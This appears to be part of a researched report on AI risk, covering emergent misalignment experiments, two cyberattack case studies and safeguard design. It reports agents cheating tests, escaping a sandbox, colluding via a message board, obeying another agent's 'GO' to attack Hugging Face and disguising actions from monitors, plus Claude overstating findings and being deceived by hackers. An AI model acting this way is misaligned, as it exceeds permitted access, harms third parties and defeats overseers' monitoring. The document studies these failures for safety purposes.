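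They also found that the misalignment spread much less if the instructions during training presented the cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. This fits the result of Betley and colleagues' control with legitimate requests, where changing the context of the behaviour also prevented much of the spread.

OpenAI's experiment with cheating had a narrower result. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, and it showed no misalignment on their main test, which looked for malicious intent and illegal or unethical advice. But it deceived people more, made up more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. The two companies' experiments differed in too many ways to show which result is more typical. The narrower result still matters here because it links two failures, agents pursuing their score and models misleading their overseers.

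### Features inside the model

Wang and colleagues then looked for the source of the spread inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate patterns called features. They picked out the 1,000 features that had increased the most after fine-tuning on bad answers and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one.

Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat, even though that model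 had passed the main test.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its early training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with those characters' other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

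But the ten features do not all produce the same failures. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm could cause factual errors. Suppressing one feature might therefore not prevent every failure.

Li, Dai and colleagues reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They found that a fine-tuned model behaved worst on prompts that the original model represented internally as similar to the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance from the data and bad behaviour was −0.73. They found no such pattern when they instead told a model to play an evil character.

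They also tested whether different kinds of bad data change a model in the same internal direction. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut the effect by about half on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment spreads more easily to a new topic than to a new kind of task.

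These results are consistent with each other if several internal changes can each cause broad misbehaviour. One batch of bad data may then cause several failures in the model trained on it. But other misaligned models may have different flaws, so finding one flaw may not let a developer fix every model.

### Failures to replicate and repairs that hide the problem

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models. In three others, it appeared in one of two training runs. The two models that showed it consistently were among the largest tested, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The effect may therefore be more common in the largest models, which could also do the most harm.

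Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early could be an easy way to prevent the misalignment, because models usually learned the intended task first. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the last version before it appeared had already learned at least 90% of the task. However, stopping early works only if the developer's tests can detect the misalignment when it starts.

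Another remedy that takes little work is to train the model on good examples afterwards. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to remove almost all of the misalignment they measured. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the original fault was in code. This is evidence for a common cause, since a correction in one area reduced failures in others.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an equally quick recovery in a different model, where 40 examples of good financial advice sharply reduced the misalignment. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They concluded that both the misalignment and its repair depend heavily on superficial features of the data.

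A repair can also work in the tests and fail elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes had confined the problem to conversations about fish and the sea.

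Training on good examples after the bad ones had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, which brought misalignment close to zero on the standard questions. When they asked for answers in a code format like that of the bad data, the misalignment rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%. This is a large improvement, but a developer who tested only with the standard questions would miss the remaining misalignment.

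Inoculation prompting also left some misalignment behind. Models that had learned from bad data with an inoculation prompt could misbehave again when later given a similar prompt, and sometimes even one with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment in the control in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. When the questions came with a similar explanation, the newer model GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o hardly ever did. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests that developers could use a model's internal activity to find the prompts that bring such behaviour back.

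### Ten failures and their repairs

If several failures shared a source, fixing one should often reduce the others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried each on a small model for about half an hour. For every failure, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

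The main experiments do not show whether repairs transfer between failures, because the agents worked on one failure at a time and used different models for different failures. For example, the agents that reduced deception used one of Google's models, while those working on sycophancy used one of Alibaba's. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repair for deception also reduced sycophancy.

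Sometimes a repair did not even transfer from one test of a failure to other tests of the same failure. In one experiment, the agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the documents it processed, but could see their score on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

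In a second set of experiments, the agents worked for a week on each of two larger models and tried to reduce ten failures at once, using a slightly different list that included deception, misinformation and harmful uplift. In the smaller model, 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten scores, and in the larger, 141 of 227 did. The ten goals are therefore compatible. But the agents were rewarded for improving every score, so the result does not show that fixing one failure also reduced the others. A direct test would be to train a model only to stop deceiving people, then measure the other nine failures.

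Harmful uplift, the failure most closely related to misuse, was the hardest to improve along with the others. It got worse in 40% of attempts on the smaller model and 22% on the larger one. The best acceptable method for the smaller model closed 9.4% of the gap for harmful uplift and 22.9% for deception. Another method, which made the model refuse more often, came close to a common remedy, closing 43.2% and 48.6%. Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests.

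### How misuse could create a new flaw

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that misuse and misalignment can make each other worse. He starts from unwanted drives, persistent patterns of behaviour that push towards an unintended result. A model that makes up a fact has made an error, but if it insists on the fact and tries to wear down a user who doubts it, the behaviour has become a drive. A drive can arise because training rewards the wrong thing, or because a useful skill carries over to situations where nobody wants it, as when a well-fed cat still hunts birds.

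According to Steinhardt, misuse makes dangerous drives more likely because it pushes a model towards more aggressive goals, and because people who misuse AI are less likely to take precautions. If a government used an AI system to attack one film studio's computers, the system might acquire a drive to infect new targets and copy itself. The damage would then spread far beyond the studio, and the government could no longer limit it.

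The fine-tuning experiments make part of this argument more plausible, since training for one harmful task can affect behaviour in other areas. A criminal who fine-tunes a model to write malicious code might end up with one that also lies to him. But most misusers instruct an existing model rather than train one, and in the cases Anthropic has reported, they generally seem to have kept control of their operations. The argument also describes an interaction between two risks, not a common cause, because removing the unwanted drive would keep the attack on the studio within the limits its organisers set but would not prevent it.

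### Which risks the evidence connects

The evidence for a common source is strongest for models that mislead their overseers and agents that pursue a score instead of their task. In OpenAI's experiment, training a model to cheat increased deception and sabotage of oversight. This result links some forms of manipulation to some failures of long-horizon autonomy. The evidence for long tasks is still indirect, because most of the experiments tested short answers. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when agents work for days.

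The link with self-improvement is weaker. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers produced, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Agents that cheat this way might pass the behavior on to their successors, but preventing it would not stop tests from going out of date.

A model's willingness to help with misuse is largely separate from broad misalignment, and either can occur without the other. Rao and colleagues found that emergent misalignment made models answer harmless questions harmfully but hardly changed how they answered harmful ones. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It had a few specific faults, including a serious one of suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it was not broadly misaligned. The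 two studies used different models and tests, so the separation may not be complete.

Even a model with no flaw of this kind can help a malicious user if the request looks harmless. For example, a fraudster might ask the model for a friendly message from a grandson with a new phone number, then send it to 500 strangers and ask those who reply for money.

A flaw in training also doesn't explain persuasion that people request. If a campaign manager asks a model for a one-sided case against a new tax so that he can mislead voters, the manipulation comes from his plan.

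## A cyberattack ordered by people and one ordered by nobody

An AI agent that does harm on a person's orders may take the same steps as one that does it unasked. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo therefore asks whether people should stop separating misuse from misalignment. Krueger also disliked the usual categories, but he wanted more attention to incentives, while Ngo wants more attention to the group that causes the harm, whether people or AI systems lead it. Two cyberattacks can test Ngo's proposal, because people ordered one and nobody ordered the other.

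### Ngo's argument

Someone who misuses an AI tool does the harm himself, but an AI agent can do it on his orders, much as a misaligned agent might on its own. Suppose two agents each empty a charity's bank account. A thief told one of them to do it, while the other's owner only told it to raise as much money as possible by Friday. The bank sees the same transfers in both cases and can freeze the account without knowing which it is dealing with. Ngo argues that misuse and misalignment look identical in many ways except at the very start, and that the start may be the wrong thing to focus on. He offered this as a provocation, based on his research at OpenAI.

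He also argues that developers who try hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the work that prevents misalignment. He compares three pairs of problems:

- A developer needs much of the same infrastructure to monitor its users as to monitor its models.
- Someone can plant a backdoor in a model, so that certain inputs make it behave quite differently. A model that has been hiding its real goals might also change its behaviour suddenly, and finding either problem in advance takes similar techniques.
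- A person can jailbreak a model by wording a request so that it gets past the model's limits. One AI system might likewise send another a message that leads it to do something bad.

Ngo thinks that, for governments, how large and powerful the groups involved are matters more than whether a threat is misuse or misalignment. If the main danger from biological weapons comes from terrorists, keeping powerful models from being freely available makes sense. If it comes from governments, publishing models may help the defenders, since governments will have such models anyway. A misaligned model on a single server in the Bahamas also poses a different threat from one deployed throughout a country's military.

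He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and companies that break the law. He says that people outside the coalition usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

### Whose values a bad outcome reflects

Katja Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, questions the usual categories, which depend on who wanted the bad outcome: people in misuse, the AI in misalignment, and nobody with power in an accident. Grace argues that a single outcome can reflect several parties' choices at once.

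In her example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and would make his struggling business thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on making 21st-century businesses succeed. This looks like misalignment, because the outcome satisfies the AI's strange goals. It also looks like misuse, because Bob foresaw the risk and put his business first. It may also be an accident on the part of the legislators who left the decision to him.

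If misuse requires intent to harm, Bob is not a misuser, since he would be happy to have both his business and a good future. But Grace's main point does not depend on that label. The disaster needed both Bob's choice and the AI's goals, so neither was the only cause. Either a law against buying the system or a system with better goals would have prevented it, but different people would have to bring about each.

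### GTG-1002

In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 launched a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that its Claude model did 80–90% of the tactical work.

People chose the targets, decided which data to take, and approved each escalation, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

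The hackers had to deceive Claude because Anthropic had trained it to avoid harmful behaviour. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be using Claude for defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, so Claude lacked the information that would have revealed their purpose.

Claude in turn misled the hackers. It often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

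The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, informed victims and worked with the authorities. By then the group had apparently passed some of its access to other teams, which a ban could not undo. These details come from Anthropic, which could not see what the group did with other developers' models.

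### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. People had told the agents to hack, but only the programs in the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

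Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

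The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also took a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI.

The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat and within hours worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it.

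The agents were wrong about the program. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the answers they already had would have passed, and the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, but the company agrees that they were trying to pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

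No person ordered the attack, but agents gave orders to one another. One agent sent hundreds of assignments in the wider effort to cheat. Another noted that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, though the sender had no authority to give any. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. However, of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined in, and the agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

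OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training. It trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During one training run, some agents earned rewards by tampering with their surroundings, and this became more common as the run went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased.

Wijk and colleagues could not check this explanation, because training was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important beyond what they mention. Their figures for the scale of the attack come from a nearly complete record of the message board. Their conclusions about motive are less certain, because they depend on the agents' written reasoning. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300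 very long transcripts.

People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, one team noticed the use of a message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff connected the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI cleared out the system the agents had taken over and resumed testing on 7 July, before the managers responsible understood what the message board meant. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began four days later.

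### The two attacks compared

| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the harm? | The people directing the operation, who wanted to steal information. | No person, as far as anyone has found. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability. |
| What did the agents pursue? | The tasks the hackers gave them, which they had described as defensive tests. | A passing score, for themselves and for other agents. |
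| Who could have noticed? | Anthropic, from the pattern of activity, and the targets. | OpenAI, which had warning signs from May, and Hugging Face. |
| What stopped it? | Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days. | Many agents reached the end of their runs, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion. OpenAI stopped the test about a week later. |
| Who answers for it? | The hackers and their government, if anyone can hold them to account. | OpenAI, although its legal liability is unsettled. |

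Grace's question is easy to answer for GTG-1002. The attack served the hackers' aims, and Claude contributed work but no aim of its own. The Hugging Face attack is closer to Bob's case. That attack did not serve OpenAI's aims, and the agents gained nothing from it. It happened because OpenAI had trained a persistent model, given it tasks it could not solve, switched off safeguards and resumed the test after a warning. OpenAI made none of these choices in order to attack Hugging Face, but it can change each of them.

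Someone who read only the agents' reasoning might mistake GTG-1002, the attack that people ordered, for the innocent case, because the hackers had told the AI that its work was legitimate. In the attack that nobody ordered, the agents often recognised that their work was not legitimate.

For the victims, the two attacks looked much more alike, as Ngo's argument implies. Hugging Face could tell that a system of AI agents had broken in, but not which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Until then, his staff had to respond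 as they would to criminals, and they still contained the attack.

### Safeguards that reach people

Account bans helped against GTG-1002, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't using a customer account that could be banned. OpenAI instead stopped the test, shut down the research model and related versions, and restricted access to their weights. Locking out only the researchers who started the test would not have stopped the agents. Shutting down a model affects more people than banning an account, however, because it also takes the model away from users who have done nothing wrong.

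Ngo's point about the size of the actor matters here too. Losing access to Claude would be a serious setback for a small criminal group without a good alternative, but a government with its own model would lose much less.

The threat of prison can't deter an AI agent, and it probably does little to deter a state's own spies. Legal liability could influence the developers in both cases. If OpenAI had expected to pay for any damage, its staff might have stopped the test in June. Liability might also lead Anthropic to check more carefully who its customers are. But spies can lie about their identity, so these checks are less certain to stop them than an order from OpenAI would be to stop its own test.

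### Safeguards that reach models

OpenAI plans to reward models for stopping safely, or asking for clarification, when a task is broken or impossible. If this training works, it would remove one of the main causes of the Hugging Face attack. It would not have helped against GTG-1002, because Claude's tasks were possible and the hackers wanted it to complete them.

Training models to question claims of authority looks more promising as a common remedy. The hackers falsely claimed a legitimate reason for their requests, and the agent that posted "GO" gave permission it had no right to give. This supports Ngo's comparison between jailbreaks and harmful messages from one AI system to another. A model that refused to attack any system without evidence of the owner's consent would have been much less useful to the hackers and would not have attacked Hugging Face.

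But the two failures were not quite the same, because Claude lacked accurate information about whom it was working for, while many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had the relevant information and went ahead anyway. Better ways of checking a user's claims would help with the first problem. The second calls for training models to act on what they already recognise. Hackers could also forge the owner's consent.

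After the incident, OpenAI created a new test and found that, without retraining, its agents could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software it provides with ChatGPT. These include protections that the company had left out of the July test. But an instruction to stay within the assigned task would not have stopped GTG-1002, because the hackers assigned the tasks.

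Isolating agents from the internet has the same limitation. OpenAI is building stronger barriers around its research systems, which should make another escape less likely. But Claude did not need to escape, because the hackers connected it to the tools and networks they wanted it to use.

Better security at the target, by contrast, helps whether or not a person ordered the attack. If Hugging Face fixes a weakness, neither a spy's agents nor a developer's runaway ones can use it again. OpenAI expects human attackers to copy the kind of cooperation its agents developed, so companies may soon face deliberate attacks that look much like the one in July. A target can prepare for both with the same work, but it cannot fix every weakness before an attacker finds it.

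### Monitoring and the replay

Monitoring is the safeguard most likely to work in both cases. Business Today reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring system after the incident. One layer looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review that model's reasoning and actions, and AI investigators can read the whole record to decide whether a person needs to intervene.

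OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with this system in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had received the alert and followed this rule in July, they would have paused the agents about an hour after the escape, well before the breach.

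The replay shows that the agents left enough evidence for a monitor to find, but a new incident would be harder to detect. OpenAI already knew what had happened and had used that knowledge to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

A live case from September is better evidence. During training, a model used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training was still running. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

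Monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had deliberately disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts studied. The tests were small and obvious, and when the agents discussed falsifying records, they were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. A monitor that relied on the same records could still miss a more careful attempt.

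Anthropic's monitoring caught GTG-1002 only after some break-ins had succeeded. A system that reviews a whole operation might have caught it sooner, since the hackers had made each task look harmless by itself. But Anthropic had a harder judgment to make than OpenAI, because a customer who asks Claude to probe a company's network may have that company's permission. The agents in the July test were not allowed on Hugging Face's servers, so an escape was a violation whatever the reason. And because the hackers had told Claude that the work was defensive, its reasoning may have contained few of the admissions that made the agents in the July test easy to catch.

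### How much of Ngo's claim survives

The claim that misuse and misalignment differ only at the start is too strong for GTG-1002. The hackers returned to approve each escalation and to choose what to steal, so people could have called off the attack at several points. The attack on Hugging Face had no such points, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it until it was over.

This difference may shrink, because hackers who come to trust their agents more may stop approving each step and leave more of the planning to them. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), the security researcher Krystal Jackson warns that vague instructions might one day lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. Suppose a criminal tells his agents to get money from an insurance company, and they shut down a hospital to put pressure on the insurer. He intended to do harm, but he did not intend to shut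 down a hospital. As such mixed cases become more common, attacks will be harder to sort into misuse and misalignment, and both Ngo's argument and Grace's will become stronger.

The idea of a misaligned coalition fits the two attacks less well. In GTG-1002, the hackers tricked one member of the supposed coalition into taking part. A locksmith who opens a door for a burglar posing as the owner has helped the burglar, but calling him part of the gang hides the best remedy, which is to ask for proof of ownership. The group that attacked Hugging Face contained no people. Its agents collected passwords and gained access to computers, but they did so to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting lasting power. Ngo's term may better suit later, more ambitious groups.

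His claim about shared technical work holds up best. Monitoring, resistance to false claims of authority and better security at the target would each have helped in both cases, though not equally. He also compares backdoors with hidden goals, but the cases provide no evidence on that pair.

The claim is weakest for prevention. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants developers to find out which "motives" lead agents to misbehave and how training and deployment produced them. For the July attack, this inquiry points to impossible tasks and rewards for cheating, which OpenAI can change. For GTG-1002, it points to a government that wanted information, and no change to Claude's training will remove that motive. A security team responding to an alert can pause the agents before it knows who, if anyone, directed them.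 It needs to know before deciding whether to restart them, because banning a customer won't fix a faulty model, and a spy can respond to retraining by trying another model.

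## The safeguards that follow from each view

If the four AI risks have a common cause, a company can lower all of them by dealing with that cause. Otherwise, it needs a separate safeguard for each. Companies don't have the money and staff to put every safeguard in place, so their view of the risks affects which ones they choose first.

### Dividing a safety budget

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company faces n risks of equal size, and a share s of each is due to a common cause. The remaining 1 − s has causes that affect only that risk. A general safeguard halves the common part of every risk, and a specific safeguard halves the remaining part of one risk. If each risk has size 1, the general safeguard removes n·s/2 and the specific one removes (1 − s)/2. The general safeguard is therefore worth

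n·s / (1 − s)

times as much as a specific one.

For four risks with a common share of 60%, the general safeguard is worth 4 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 6 times as much as the specific one. If the common share is only 20%, the ratio is 4 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 1, so the two are worth the same. If both safeguards have the same price, a company facing four risks should therefore buy the general one first whenever the common cause accounts for more than 20% of each risk, even if most of the harm has other causes.

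The advantage of general safeguards shrinks as more are added, because a second one halves only the risk the first one left. If the common cause's share is 60%, the first general safeguard is worth six specific ones, the second is worth three, the third 1.5, and the fourth 0.75. Even someone who is sure of a large common cause should therefore add some specific safeguards before a fourth general one.

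In practice, nobody knows s. Suppose each of the four risks counts for 100 points, for a total of 400, and the company can afford three safeguards. Each specific safeguard addresses a different risk.

| Purchase | Points removed if the common share is 60% | Points removed if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Three general | 210 | 70 |
| Two general, one specific | 200 | 100 |
| One general, two specific | 160 | 120 |
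| Three specific | 60 | 120 |

Choosing two general safeguards and one specific one removes 10 fewer points than the best plan in the first case and 20 fewer in the second. Choosing only specific safeguards is the worst mistake, because it removes 150 fewer points than the best plan if the common share turns out to be 60%.

A flaw in training probably doesn't account for an equal share of each risk, however. The fine-tuning experiments linked models that deceive their overseers with agents that cheat for a score, but found little connection with misuse. Suppose the flaw accounts for half of the risk from manipulation and from long-horizon autonomy, a fifth of the risk from self-improvement and none of the risk from misuse. A general safeguard then removes 60 points, a specific one against misuse removes 50, and one against self-improvement removes 40. The company would buy these three, in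 that order.

Side effects can change which safeguard a company should buy first. For example, better alignment can make a model more useful to criminals. If the general safeguard in the last example also added 20 points to misuse, it would remove only 40 points overall, and the company should buy the safeguard against misuse first.

### When safeguards fail together

Companies also use several safeguards against the same harm, so that it occurs only if all of them fail. This is called defence in depth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes it as creating "safety through redundancy". How much safety it creates depends on whether the safeguards fail independently.

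Suppose a company has three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But suppose a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from an event that disables all three at once. Reliability engineers estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, in which p is the chance that one safeguard fails and β is the shared part of its failures. The chance that all three fail is about

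β·p + ((1 − β)·p)³

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the probability of complete failure is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2%. The company would see about 20 complete failures in 1,000 dangerous situations, instead of the one it expected.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared event would disable that one too. Making each safeguard twice as reliable would halve the risk, to about 1%. Reducing the shared part from a fifth to a twentieth would help more, cutting the risk to about 0.6%. A company with several safeguards may therefore gain more by making them different than by adding another.

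AI safeguards could fail together because one management decision weakens them all, as Leveson argued about chemical plants, or because they depend on similar models. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it expected models soon to do most of its security work, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards would improve as its models did. This could help defenders keep pace, but if the model being watched, the model watching it and the model checking the barriers all learned from similar data, they may share a blind spot. Nobody has published a value of β for such a system.

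Google combines different kinds of safeguard in its Gemini agents. AI classifiers check emails and web pages for hidden instructions meant to take over the agent. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, no detector catches every attempt, so fixed rules outside the model also restrict which links the agent can open. These rules still apply if the classifier misses an instruction and the agent follows it. The agent also works inside an isolated virtual computer and must ask the user before certain high-impact actions.

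Relying on one safeguard for several risks also means that a single failure can leave all of them unwatched. Suppose a company replaces four independent monitors, one for each risk, with a single monitor for all four. If every monitor fails 10% of the time, an average of 0.4 risks go unwatched under either arrangement. But the four separate monitors all fail together only 0.01% of the time, while the single monitor leaves all four risks unwatched 10% of the time. The single monitor may still be the better purchase if it costs a quarter as much.

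### Thresholds based on capability

The three leading developers decide how much protection a model needs mainly by testing what it can do. When a model reaches a set capability level, the company must have stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not release a model that has reached the "High" level in one of these until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

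OpenAI groups the risks differently in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The categories are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes self-improvement, which is a separate category in the first framework. The second framework also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas the first covers only those of thousands of deaths.

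OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control treat long-horizon autonomy and the deception of overseers as one problem. A model in the second tier matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring. A model in the third surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether it is evading control. The tiers are hard to apply to a model that works alone for weeks but is honest, or to one that deceives skilfully but can't finish a long task. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement.

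Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework groups weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under misuse, and treats AI research and misalignment separately. The companies agree that different dangers need different tests, which favours the view that these are separate problems, but they group the dangers differently and disagree most about manipulation.

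A capability threshold does not measure how much damage an agent could do with the access its owner gives it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Suppose better training cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 10% to 1%, but wider access raises the possible damage from $1 million to $20 million. The expected yearly loss then doubles from $100,000 to $200,000.

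Thresholds can also change when a competitor takes more risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly for competitive reasons. Under both policies, competition could weaken safeguards against every risk at once.

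### OpenAI's four layers

Once a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI protects against several risks with the same safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers:

- Alignment trains the model to behave as its developers intend.
- Sandboxing limits which files, tools and networks the model can reach.
- Blocking safeguards examine requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones.
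- Monitoring looks for unusual behaviour, so that people or automated systems can intervene.

OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring |
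| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, blocking safeguards and later investigation |

A model in training may not have finished its safety training, so OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone at the research stage. The attack on Hugging Face showed that isolation alone was not enough either. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind three barriers that teams of its strongest models try to break through. Research can also involve more agents than ordinary use does. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

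When OpenAI moves a model into internal use, the model loses much of its isolation and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Staff who use the coding agent Codex normally have to use it with a tool that asks them to approve risky actions.

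After release, OpenAI also has to deal with customers who intend harm. Its investigators combine information from several accounts, which can reveal a plan that no single request shows. The company limits some capabilities to approved users, such as security specialists in its Daybreak programme and life scientists using its Rosalind model. These restrictions are specific to misuse and would do nothing about an agent that breaks out of a training environment.

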